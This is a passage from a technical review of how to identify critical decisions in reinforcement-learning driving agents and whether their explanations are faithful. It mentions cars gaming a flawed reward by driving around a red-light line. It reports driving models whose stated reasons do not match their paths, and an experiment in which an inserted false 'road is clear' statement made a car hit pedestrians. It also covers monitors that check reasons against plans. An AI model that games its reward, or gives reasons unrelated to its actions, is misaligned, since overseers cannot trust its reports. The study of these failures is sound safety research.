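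Time to collision also works poorly at junctions. Westhofen and colleagues point out that it is infinite unless both vehicles are predicted to be in the same place at the same moment, which is rare when their paths cross. They recommend combining several measures at junctions.

Both measures are highest when the car can no longer avoid a crash. This fits the definition of criticality that Westhofen and colleagues use, which is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. That definition describes the danger of the scene but does not specify whether the car still has a useful choice.

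Other danger scores are based on signs that the driver reacted. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) selects training data partly by how abruptly an expert driver's acceleration or rate of turn changes. An emergency stop for a pedestrian scores high, but easing off 40 metres away scores low, and so does never reacting and hitting the pedestrian.

### The spread of action values

A direct way to measure how much a choice matters is to compare the action values in the same state. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state critical if the best action is much better than a random one:

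max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > threshold

At 9 metres the average is (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the difference is 55. At 7 metres the difference is zero, because every action gives the same return.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the action values instead. They start from all the variation in the return and subtract the part that remains once the action is fixed:

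importance = Var(return | s) − E[Var(return | s, a)] = Var[Q(s, a)]

The rest of the variation comes from chance, such as whether a pedestrian steps out. Subtracting it leaves the part due to the choice of action. Karino and colleagues give every action equal weight, so the importance at 9 metres is 55², or 3,025.

One test of the measure used a maze where a column of cliffs had a single gap. The gap was the most important state by this measure, since a wrong step there ended the episode. When the agent had to take its best-known action 95% of the time in the most important tenth of states, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450.

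In the video game Breakout, the state stopped being critical once the paddle was certain to reach the ball. The state of the car at 7 metres isn't critical either, because the bad outcome is already settled.

Because action values are averages, the spread between them can understate rare disasters. At the crossing in the first section, holding speed hits the pedestrian one time in ten. Yet braking has a value of 8.1 and holding speed −0.9, so the best value exceeds the average of the two by only 4.5.

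Some methods use the policy's action probabilities instead of its values. Huang and colleagues propose low entropy, which means the policy strongly prefers a few actions, as a sign of a critical state. *CARL: Criticality-Aware Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is unrelated to the driving planner CaRL, uses high entropy instead, because several actions then look plausible.

The low-entropy and high-entropy rules can select opposite states. A trained policy might brake with a probability of 99% at 9 metres and give all actions similar probabilities at 40 metres. The low-entropy rule would mark the state at 9 metres as critical, and the high-entropy rule the one at 40. High entropy can show where an agent is undecided, but not whether the decision matters. Ordinary training can also make a policy nearly deterministic everywhere, so every state looks critical under the low-entropy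 rule. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies to act as randomly as possible where the choice has little effect, but they still found action values more reliable.

### The empty road problem

Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, define criticality as a number between 0 and 1 that is proportional to the variance of the best achievable action values. They compare it to a driving instructor's warning that tells a student to watch out but not what to do. If the student then hits an obstacle, the warning shows which earlier decision to reconsider.

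A later paper, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022), raises a problem with this definition. A car on an empty, straight road seems to face no critical decision, but a sudden turn of the wheel could send it into a wall. Spielberg and Azaria note that the variance may still be low if most of the available actions are harmless.

The result depends on which actions the designer includes. Suppose the car in the example can also swerve into the parked cars, which gives a return of −100.

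| Distance | Brake | Hold speed | Swerve | Variance | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 9.8 | 10 | −100 | 2,684 | 36.7 |
| 9 m | 10 | −100 | −100 | 2,689 | 73.3 |

The variance is now almost the same at both distances, because one bad action among three produces about as much variance as one good action among three. The difference between the best value and the average separates the two distances better, but it still makes the quiet moment at 40 metres look fairly critical.

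*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger example against using variance to measure criticality. If one of 21 actions yields a reward of 100 and the rest yield −100, choosing any action but the best lowers the reward by 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards are spread evenly from −100 to 100, choosing at random lowers the reward by only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

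Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. If the policy swerves once in 10,000 decisions at 40 metres and otherwise holds speed, the variance falls from 2,684 to about 1.2. This solves the empty road problem, but it makes criticality depend on the agent's skill. At 9 metres, the weighted variance is 1,089 for a policy that brakes 90% of the time and otherwise holds speed, but only about 12 if it brakes 99.9% of the time.

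Spielberg and Azaria consider this dependence intuitive. For example, a three-point shot matters more to a professional basketball player than to a novice who will probably miss. But the dependence is awkward for safety, because a life-or-death decision stops counting as critical once the agent reliably gets it right.

### Advantage, and how Gigaflow uses it

The advantage of an action is A = Q − V. Its average square equals the weighted variance just described, so the advantage also depends on the agent's skill. In the example, V at 9 metres is 10 because the policy always brakes there. Holding speed therefore has an advantage of −110, and braking has an advantage of zero. When the car correctly brakes, the advantage of its action doesn't show that the decision mattered.

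That is useful in training, where the aim is to find decisions from which the agent can still learn. Most driving is routine, and the network that estimates state values soon predicts its return accurately. The advantages are then close to zero, and those samples barely change the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard a sample from Gigaflow's training data if

|A| < 0.01 × A_max

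where A_max is a moving average of the largest absolute advantage in each round. Multiplying all rewards by ten would not change which samples remain, since the threshold would grow by the same factor.

This advantage filtering discards about 80% of samples on average, and over 90% early in training. The simulator still generates them, but PPO doesn't calculate weight updates from them. Training speed rose from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second.

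Filtering also seemed to improve the final policy. In a comparison that used about 30% of the full computing budget, the version without filtering levelled off at a substantially lower score on CARLA's LAV benchmark. It also ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a similar filter in a strategy game and found that it only sped up training. After 24 hours, agents trained with the filter were 150 to 250 Elo rating points stronger than agents trained without it, but they learned no more from each game frame. Many of the frames the filter discarded came from positions where the outcome was already decided.

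If A_max is 110 in the braking example, the threshold is 1.1. A policy that brakes 99.9% of the time at 9 metres has a state value of 9.89, so braking has an advantage of 0.11. The filter discards it but keeps a rare failure to brake. The filter therefore selects surprises, some of which are bad luck. For example, if another driver unexpectedly rams the car, the estimated advantage can be large even though no action would have helped.

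### Replacing the action

Instead of relying on the agent's value estimates, a researcher can change the action in a simulator and see what happens. Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the average return lost when random actions replace the policy's choices for n steps:

criticality(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return with n random actions from time t]

After those n steps, the agent follows its policy again. If n = 1 and the policy picks the best action, the result equals the best action value minus the average action value. A larger n gives earlier warning. At 10 metres, one random action lowers the expected return by 0.1, but two lower it by about 28, because one time in four the car holds its speed twice and can no longer stop.

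Grushin and colleagues estimate this by saving the simulator's state and replaying from it at least ten times with different random actions. Collecting the data for two agents on each of two Atari games took about a week on one computer, so the method is too slow to use while driving. They therefore relate the results to a measure that is quick to compute, such as the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action values. Mask-based importance, which belongs with the intervention experiments, also replaces actions.

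### The last moment to avoid the crash

For a chosen manoeuvre, Westhofen and colleagues give a formula for the latest time at which starting it still prevents the collision. For braking in front of a stationary pedestrian, the time left is

time to brake = (d − v² / 2a) / v

At 9 metres this is (9 − 8.3)/10, or about 0.07 seconds. The car's next decision comes in 0.1 seconds, so this is its last chance to brake in time. Time to react is the largest such value across several manoeuvres, usually braking, steering and accelerating. If the lane beside the car were free, the car might still be able to avoid a collision by steering after it was too late to brake.

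Irfan and colleagues use a related rule to choose which decision to explain. Of the last ten decisions before a failure, they select the last one at which their trained agent would have acted differently. This decision may come too late to prevent the failure. If a car never brakes, a better agent would act differently at 9 metres, at 7 metres and at every later step until the impact, so the rule would select the decision at 1 metre. A separate test, in which the better agent takes over at that point, is needed to show whether a different choice would still have helped.

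### Critical decisions and mistaken decisions

Criticality measures what is at stake in a state, while a mistake is a poor choice in that state. The cost of a mistake, often called regret, is

regret(s, a) = max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)

At 9 metres, the decision is equally critical whether the car brakes or holds its speed, although braking has a regret of 0 and holding speed has a regret of 110. Braking at 40 metres is a mistake under this reward, but its regret is only 0.2. A list of a policy's most critical decisions may therefore contain only good ones.

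Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's critical states can reveal a problem:

- It does not treat a state as critical when it should, such as a red light.
- It treats a harmless state as critical, such as a distant car ahead.
- It recognises a critical state but prefers the wrong action.

Grushin and colleagues' true criticality can miss mistakes because it compares random actions with whatever the policy does. If a policy brakes everywhere except at 9 metres, its return there is −100, while a random action averages −45. The criticality is therefore −55, and the negative value means that a random action would be better. If the policy never brakes, braking once at random doesn't save the pedestrian, and the criticality is zero. Comparing the policy with the best possible one would solve this, but finding the best policy may be impractical.

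### When the agent's values are wrong

The action values in the example are exact, but a trained agent has only estimates. At 9 metres, an agent that has never hit a pedestrian might value holding speed at 9.9 and braking at 10, and would therefore rate its most dangerous decision as trivial.

An agent can perform well overall and still misjudge how much is at stake in some situations. One of Grushin and colleagues' agents won almost every point in the video game Pong, yet its network appeared to underestimate the stakes at times. Simulating the alternative actions can correct such estimates if the simulator is accurate.

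A low state value is a different warning sign. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that Gigaflow's value network gave low values to cars taking corners too fast or about to collide. Its estimate also fell when a speeding car approached a queue at a red light, even if the policy could not reduce the danger and did not change its action. State value can therefore reveal danger when the action values do not differ, as at 7 metres, where both actions are worth −100.

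### When the reward is flawed

Even perfect estimates reflect only what the reward function includes. At 7 metres, braking would cut the impact speed from 10 m/s to 4 m/s, which could save the pedestrian's life. The example's reward function gives every collision the same penalty, so this decision looks irrelevant. Gigaflow's collision penalty grows by 0.1 for each metre per second, so braking would reduce it by 0.6.

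The policy in the example also stops just 67 centimetres from the pedestrian. Most people would say it should have slowed down much earlier, but the reward has no penalty for near misses. The spread of action values is therefore still largest at 9 metres rather than at that earlier point.

A flawed reward can make the safer action look like the mistake. In the first section's example, where the pedestrian stepped out one time in 200, holding speed was worth about 8.5 and braking 8.1. The small gap makes the choice look unimportant, and braking is the error when judged by regret. The same problem arises with the cars that Sisask and colleagues saw driving around a red-light line. If the detour earns more reward than waiting, it will count as a good decision in a value-based analysis.

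The size of the gap is partly arbitrary too. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every gap ten times as large, so a fixed threshold would mark more states as critical. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) finds the critical states under a reward that the tester trusts, rather than the agent's own, then checks whether the agent picks an action that is best under that reward. This can expose flaws that a check against the agent's own values would miss, but only if the tester's reward is right.

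### Choosing a definition

Emergency braking needs a measure of physical danger, because it has to work whatever the policy has learned. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes earlier systems that brake once no steering, braking or accelerating manoeuvre can avoid the collision. In the example, this happens at 8 metres. Braking there reduces the impact speed to 2 m/s, but a value-based measure with a flat collision penalty would not trigger it.

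The absolute advantage is the most useful measure for training because it concentrates computing time on surprising results. It is a poor guide to which decisions a finished policy must get right. To identify those decisions, a developer needs the spread of action values over a realistic set of actions, preferably calculated with a separately checked reward.

A human supervisor needs a warning before the agent errs. Grushin and colleagues calculate a safety margin, the number of consecutive random actions an agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 5, the margin in the example is one action at 10 metres and zero at 9 metres. At 7 metres the margin is unlimited because random actions can no longer make the outcome worse, so a supervisor would also need a measure of danger.

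They tested the idea on agents playing the shooting game Beamrider, not on driving. For one agent, the quick measure was in the top 5% of its values just before 47% of the agent's losses. For another, the figure was 22%. Watching only the most critical moments could therefore catch many failures but would miss more than half.

The best starting point for a crash investigation is the last moment when the crash could have been avoided. An investigator can find this moment by working backward from the impact, replaying the drive with different actions until one prevents the crash. But the important mistake may have come earlier, when a careful human driver would already have slowed down.

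## Explanations read from a trained agent

A measure of criticality can identify which decision mattered in a drive, but not why the policy made it. Developers often look for the reason in the agent's learned values, in its sensitivity to parts of the scene, or in sentences that some recent models write before they act. These methods usually take less computation than replaying a drive many times. However, the explanations they produce can be convincing and wrong, so an auditor needs to know what evidence would refute them.

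### A separate value for each reward term

An action value of 8.1 for braking does not show whether the car brakes for a pedestrian or for a smoother ride. Reward decomposition keeps the two apart. If the reward is a sum of terms, the agent can learn one action value per term, and these add up to the usual one:

Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a)

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces reward decomposition to Van Seijen and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to make learning more efficient. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using it for explanation in 2019. The separate values can share most of one neural network. In a simulated highway task, the agent with separate values learned about as well as an ordinary one.

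The parts only add up correctly if they all assume the same next action. The value for term c therefore moves toward

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest total value in the next state. If each part assumed its own best action instead, the collision value might describe a car that parks and the progress value a car that never brakes.

In the crossing example from the first section, a pedestrian steps out one time in 200. Holding speed was worth about 8.5 and braking 8.1, so the agent drove on. Now we add a speed bump just before the crossing and a comfort term that subtracts 2 for hitting it at full speed. The bump is one second away, so discounting reduces the penalty to 1.8.

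| Reward term | Brake | Hold speed | Brake minus hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8.1 | 8.955 | −0.855 |
| Collision | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Comfort | 0 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Total | 8.1 | 6.705 | +1.395 |

The car now brakes. The lower collision risk is worth only 0.45, which doesn't make up for the lost time, so the pedestrian alone doesn't explain the braking, although a bystander would think it did. The same agent would hold its speed at a flat crossing.

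*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the comparison in the last column a reward difference explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. Here that set contains only comfort, since its gain of 1.8 exceeds the total loss of 0.855.

An auditor may conclude from this table that comfort was the deciding factor, according to the agent's estimates. The auditor can test this conclusion by removing the bump in the simulator. If the car still brakes, the conclusion is wrong. The estimates may also be wrong, and the auditor can check them against the penalties the car collects over many runs from this state.

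Decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of terms. Jaeger and colleagues multiply the progress reward by factors for lane position and speed, so neither factor has a separate share of the total. The explanation also depends on the type of agent. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest total value, so the values of the parts are the basis of its choice. PPO adjusts the policy directly, so the values describe what an action leads to, but not what in the network produced the action.

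A value can also be split by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) describes an action by the outcomes expected at each future step, for both the chosen action and alternatives. This would distinguish a collision risk one second ahead from an equal risk ten seconds ahead, a difference that can be lost in a single discounted number.

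### Saliency maps and what they leave open

Unlike reward terms, a saliency map can show which objects in the scene the policy responded to. It colours each part of an image by its influence on the output. One method measures this influence with the gradient, which is how much an action's score changes for a tiny change in each pixel. Another covers one patch at a time and records how much the output changes. Saliency maps are a form of attribution, which means dividing responsibility for an output among the inputs.

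Suppose the gradient map for a braking car highlights the area around a pedestrian on a crossing. The car may be braking for the pedestrian, but that area also includes the painted stripes under the pedestrian's feet, and a network that brakes for stripes could produce much the same map. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) adds that gradient maps don't account for what the agent will do later.

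Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such readings in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They reviewed how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that many of the resulting claims were subjective or impossible to falsify. They then derived predictions from some claims and tested them by changing the game. In Breakout, for example, researchers had taken bright areas around a gap in the wall of bricks as evidence that the agent had learned to aim for such tunnels. If so, the bright areas should have moved with the tunnel when the wall was mirrored, but they did not. Atrey, Clary and Jensen concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it.

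The equivalent test for the car at the crossing is to erase the pedestrian and leave the stripes. If the car still brakes, the obvious reading of the map, that the car brakes for the pedestrian, is wrong. Until someone runs this test, that reading is only a hypothesis.

### Attribution maps as a warning of bad plans

A map can be useful as a warning even if it is not a correct explanation. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the map's shape can be used to identify plans that are likely to be bad. They tested three published planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which turn images from six cameras into a path for the car. These planners were not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning, so the study tests the method rather than any driving reward.

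The researchers divided the images into small regions and searched for those that the path depended on. A region ranks highly if the planner produces nearly the same path from the selected regions alone, and a very different path without them. Three statistics then describe how concentrated the resulting map is:

- Entropy is low when a small part of the six images accounts for most of the influence.
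- Spatial variance is low when the influence within each image is clustered around one spot.
- The Gini coefficient is 0 when all six cameras matter equally and 0.83 when only one matters.

The idea was that a planner is fragile if it relies on very little of what its cameras show. Yang and colleagues used the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, to fit simple models that predict two kinds of risk from the statistics: the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, and whether the planned path would overlap with an obstacle. For collisions, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen plan with an overlap receives a higher risk score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5.

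| Measure | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with path error | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Collisions, from the attribution map | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| The same, on scenes not used for fitting | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Collisions, from the number and layout of objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Collisions, from maps made with an older method, RISE | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |

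The signal is real but modest. It persists in new scenes, and crowded streets alone do not explain it. Adding ten further controls, including the car's own speed, did not change that conclusion. But a correlation of 0.31 explains only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking of path errors. If a developer used the score to flag a tenth of the plans in new scenes, it would catch about 40% of the worst tenth, compared with 10% for a random selection, and about six in ten flags would be false alarms.

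The most informative statistic also differed between planners. It was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD and spatial variance for GenAD, so a developer would have to refit the score for each new planner. The calculation took about 3 to 21 minutes per plan, which is too slow to use in a moving car. The planners never drove, so a "collision" here is an overlap between a planned path and the recorded position of an obstacle.

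An auditor may use such a score to decide which plans to inspect first. Even that use would be refuted if the score did no better than chance for some planner. The study doesn't establish that relying on a small region caused the bad plans, because a difficult scene could produce both a concentrated map and a large error.

### Gigaflow's maps of danger and influence

Gigaflow's agents receive a list of road users instead of camera images, so researchers can test how a whole car or pedestrian influences an agent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined both the policy and the value network.

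To map danger, they placed a car at every point on a stretch of road, facing along the nearest lane, and recorded the value network's estimate. They repeated this with the car at several speeds, near another vehicle travelling at 36 km/h. When the car was stationary, the estimates were low in front of the other vehicle, which would hit it. As the car's speed increased, the low estimates shifted to the area behind the other vehicle, where the car would hit it. Learning only to keep a distance would not explain this shift. The estimates also responded to a blocked road 156 metres ahead, and the policy took another route.

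These maps show expected return, which is not the same as danger. With a collision penalty of 100, a 1% risk of crashing lowers the value by 1, and so does a delay with a penalty of 1. A separate value network for each reward term would distinguish crash risk from delay. To check whether a map shows danger, a researcher can simulate many drives from high-value and low-value points and see whether cars crash more often from the low-value ones.

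To measure influence, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one road user at a time. For the value network, they recorded how much each road user's presence lowered the estimate. For the policy, they used mutual information, which measures how much the action probabilities depend on whether the road user is there. For example, if the policy brakes 90% of the time when a pedestrian is present and 10% of the time when the pedestrian is absent, and both cases count equally, the mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. It is zero if the probabilities are the same in both cases.

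This is stronger evidence than a bright patch on an image, because it shows that the policy's output changes when the pedestrian disappears. But removing road users one at a time can miss a shared cause. If the car would brake for either of two pedestrians crossing side by side, removing just one changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. An auditor should therefore also remove groups before concluding from a low score that the policy ignores a pedestrian. The measure also covers only a single moment. To find out whether the drive would have ended differently, the auditor needs an experiment in which the car keeps driving, such as the masking experiments in the next section.

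### Decision trees that imitate a policy

Unlike all the methods so far, which describe particular scenes, a decision tree can describe a whole policy. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about named inputs, such as "Is the gap under 9.5 metres?", and ends in an action. To build one, a researcher records the trained policy's actions in many states and fits a tree that predicts them.

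Like any policy trained by imitation, the tree can reach states that the recordings do not cover. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore let the tree act, recorded what the original policy would have done in the states it reached, and trained the tree again. It also gave more weight to states with a large gap between the best and worst action values, so that the tree's limited number of splits would be used for critical decisions.

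Consider again the car approaching a stationary pedestrian, with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds. Suppose its speed never exceeds 15 m/s and the fitted tree has these rules:

- At 10 m/s or less, brake if the gap is under 9.5 metres.
- Above 10 m/s, brake if the gap is under 20.5 metres.
- Otherwise, hold speed.

Two calculations are enough to verify that this tree never brakes too late, provided that the pedestrian stays still and the brakes work as modelled. The worst case for the lower speeds is 10 m/s with a gap of 9.5 metres. Holding speed for one more step leaves 8.5 metres, and the car needs 8.3 to stop. The worst case for the higher speeds is 15 m/s with a gap of 20.5 metres, which leaves 19 metres when the car needs 18.75. Every other state in which the tree holds speed has more room. The result covers infinitely many states, which test drives cannot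 do. Proving this for a network with thousands of weights is much harder.

The tree leaves out detail. At 11 m/s, a policy that brakes as late as it safely can would start braking at 11.2 metres, while this tree starts at 20.5 metres. Adding more speed ranges brings the tree closer to the policy but makes it longer and harder to read. Trees are also a poor fit for camera images, because a reader learns almost nothing from a question about the brightness of a single pixel.

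The proof applies to the car if the tree replaces the network, but if the network keeps driving, the proof applies only where the two agree. A single state in which the network holds speed too long would then refute the claim that the network is safe, even if average agreement is high. A tree that matches 99.9% of the network's decisions still differs from it about 0.6 times in a drive of 600 decisions, and that difference may occur in a safety-critical decision.

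### Driving models that state their reasons

Vision-language-action models seem to offer a more direct explanation. They process camera images, write a short text about the scene and then produce a path, so a person can read why the car is about to slow down. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this type that writes a driving decision and its cause, then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

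The model first learned by imitation from 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the driver's decisions. Annotators could use only the two seconds of video before a decision to identify its causes. This kept them from explaining the decision by later events, which the driver could not have known about.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning. The model produces several reasons and paths for the same scene, and training makes those with an above-average reward more likely. The reward has three parts:

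- Another large model grades the reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference reason for the scene.
- A set of rules checks whether the path matches the stated decision in both speed and steering. The model receives 1 if both match and 0 otherwise.
- A path reward penalises collisions, abrupt movements and distance from the human driver's path.

NVIDIA tested the parts separately on a small version with half a billion weights.

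| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement of reason and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding the reasoning alone made the explanations much better but the driving less consistent with them. Judging a model by how sensible its reasons sound can therefore be misleading. Adding the agreement reward fixed the inconsistency and also reduced the path error.

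Neither score shows that the model's stated reason caused its path. The grader compares the text with a reason for what the human driver did, so a high grade means the model explained the human's decision well. Agreement can rise either because the path follows the text or because the text describes a path the model would have taken anyway.

In other models, reinforcement learning does not address the link to the text. The model in *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes the scene, identifies critical objects, estimates the risk, considers alternatives and chooses a manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning then tunes the part of the network that outputs the path. On a benchmark of simulated accidents, the model reached a language accuracy of 84.2% and a collision rate of 3.36%, but these separate scores cannot show whether the language helped it avoid collisions.

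### Whether the stated reason caused the action

Changing the stated reason while keeping the images the same shows whether the reason affects the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The R1 weights that NVIDIA released were trained only by imitation, whereas version 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

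Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the shift this caused. The table shows the remaining average shift in the path, in metres, for three of the models on recordings of real driving. The last row gives the effect of blanking the cameras, for comparison.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
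|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether text is present than on its content. Alpamayo 1.5 responds consistently to the content. The largest shift in its path is less than a fifth of that caused by blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues regard the text's effect as weak. But losing all vision is an extreme comparison, and rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, enough to matter on a road.

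Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the paths that followed. When Alpamayo 1.5's reason gave a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, tested on another dataset, the path matched in 187 of 202 cases. The test may misjudge small manoeuvres, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right. Even so, an auditor could not use Alpamayo's stated direction to predict where the car would go.

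The researchers also erased the object named in the reason from the images. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, so the text does depend on the scene. However, the planned path did not always change with the reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed about the same.

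Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced models' reasons while the models drove in CARLA. They found that agreement between a model's reasons and its driving can be misleading. ORION, another model of this type, had the best overall match between stated and actual changes of speed, but the text affected its driving regardless of what it meant. A reason that had previously made ORION brake reduced its planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres, and the same words shuffled into nonsense reduced it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" reduced it by 0.85 metres.

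Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its stated reasons less often, partly because the text still called for slowing down after the car had almost stopped. But the meaning of the text did affect its driving. On an empty road, a false report of a car ahead left it 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues consider the size of these effects an upper limit, since Alpamayo was trained on real images, which differ from CARLA's graphics.

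The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its lack of reinforcement learning. That is plausible because NVIDIA rewarded agreement directly, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Manalu and colleagues state that the two models differ only in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, while Nguyen and colleagues say that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Neither group tested the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA says has 34 billion weights and was also trained with reinforcement learning.

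An auditor can conclude very little from the text of a stated reason alone. The reason probably influenced the decision if editing its meaning changes the car's path in the expected direction, while paraphrasing or shuffling it does not. If nonsense works equally well in its place, the reason did not influence the decision.

If an agent's stated reason influences how the car drives, an error in that reason can cause a driving error. Nguyen and colleagues placed a real obstacle in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and repeatedly inserted the statement that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted statement. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a parked car.

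*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that compare Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons with its planned paths during the drive, and tests them on 150 pairs. Such a monitor could catch a plan to keep going when the stated reason says the car will stop, but it would miss a false report of a clear road followed by acceleration, because the reason and the path are consistent.

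## Experiments that change a decision and let the car drive on

A researcher can test whether a decision affected how a drive ended by changing one of the car's actions, letting it drive on under its usual policy and comparing the outcomes. If the car crashed after holding its speed but stops safely when it brakes instead, holding speed was a cause of the crash. Removing a pedestrian from the policy's input shows only whether the next action changes, not whether the drive would have ended differently.

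### Replacing one action

The experiment starts from a saved moment in a simulated drive. The researcher runs the rest of the drive under the original policy, then goes back to the saved moment, replaces the action and lets the same policy drive to the end again. The difference in return between the two runs is the effect of replacing the action.

At the crossing in the first section, the pedestrian steps out one time in ten, so a single rerun may show no benefit from braking. To measure how risky the decision was, the researcher can run each action a hundred times and should see about ten collisions after holding speed and none after braking. This is an intervention, and its result is an average over the possible random outcomes. To explain one particular crash, the researcher instead uses a counterfactual, in which the pedestrian steps out exactly as before and only the car's action changes.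 *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference between the two.

The computation needed to test several decisions in a row grows quickly. With nine possible actions, there are 59,049 sequences of five decisions, so Grushin and colleagues estimate criticality from a sample of them.

They also stop each rerun after h steps and estimate that this leaves out a share γʰ of the effect. With γ = 0.98, keeping that share below 5% takes 149 steps, or about 30 seconds at five decisions per second. The estimate assumes that the effect is spread evenly over time, which is doubtful for driving because most of the effect may come from one collision.

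### How StateMask finds the moments that matter

Rerunning every moment of every drive takes too long. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask network, to learn where an agent's actions matter. They need to see the agent's observations and ask which action it would take, but they don't need its weights or value estimates. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the policy they want to explain and estimate its average total reward from 500 runs.
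2. At each step, the mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1.
3. If the output is 0, the agent takes the action its policy chose. If it is 1, the agent takes a random different action.
4. PPO adjusts the mask network to bring the total reward of the masked agent close to that of the original.
5. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask network leaves the action alone.

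The objective is

minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. The mask network could achieve a perfect result by never masking anything, so it must also mask at least a set share of the steps.

In the braking example, a car approaches a pedestrian at 10 m/s and can either brake or hold its speed. Replacing the policy's action lowers the return by 0.2 at 40 metres, by 110 at 9 metres and not at all at 7 metres, where the crash is already unavoidable. The mask network can therefore randomise the action at 40 and 7 metres but not at 9. Comparing exact action values would identify the same moment, but StateMask does not depend on the agent's value estimates, which may be wrong.

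The absolute value makes training difficult. A simple algorithm would raise the masked agent's reward when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, and each change could overshoot. Cheng and colleagues restrict each update so that, in theory, the gap keeps shrinking.

The researchers tested StateMask on ten games and control tasks, none of which involved driving. The masked agents' total reward differed from the original agents' by 5% on average and by 15% in the worst case. In Pong, the mask network kept the agent's actions when the ball was approaching its paddle and randomised them when the ball was flying away. Attacking the agent during the 10% of steps with the highest StateMask importance cut its win rate by 85 percentage points. When the researchers instead chose steps by the gap between the best and the average action value, the win rate fell by 36 points.

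StateMask compares total rewards, so opposite effects can cancel out. If randomising a good decision lowers the reward by 50 points and randomising a mistake in the same drive raises it by 50, the total stays the same. The mask network can then treat both decisions as unimportant, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### RICE's simpler objective

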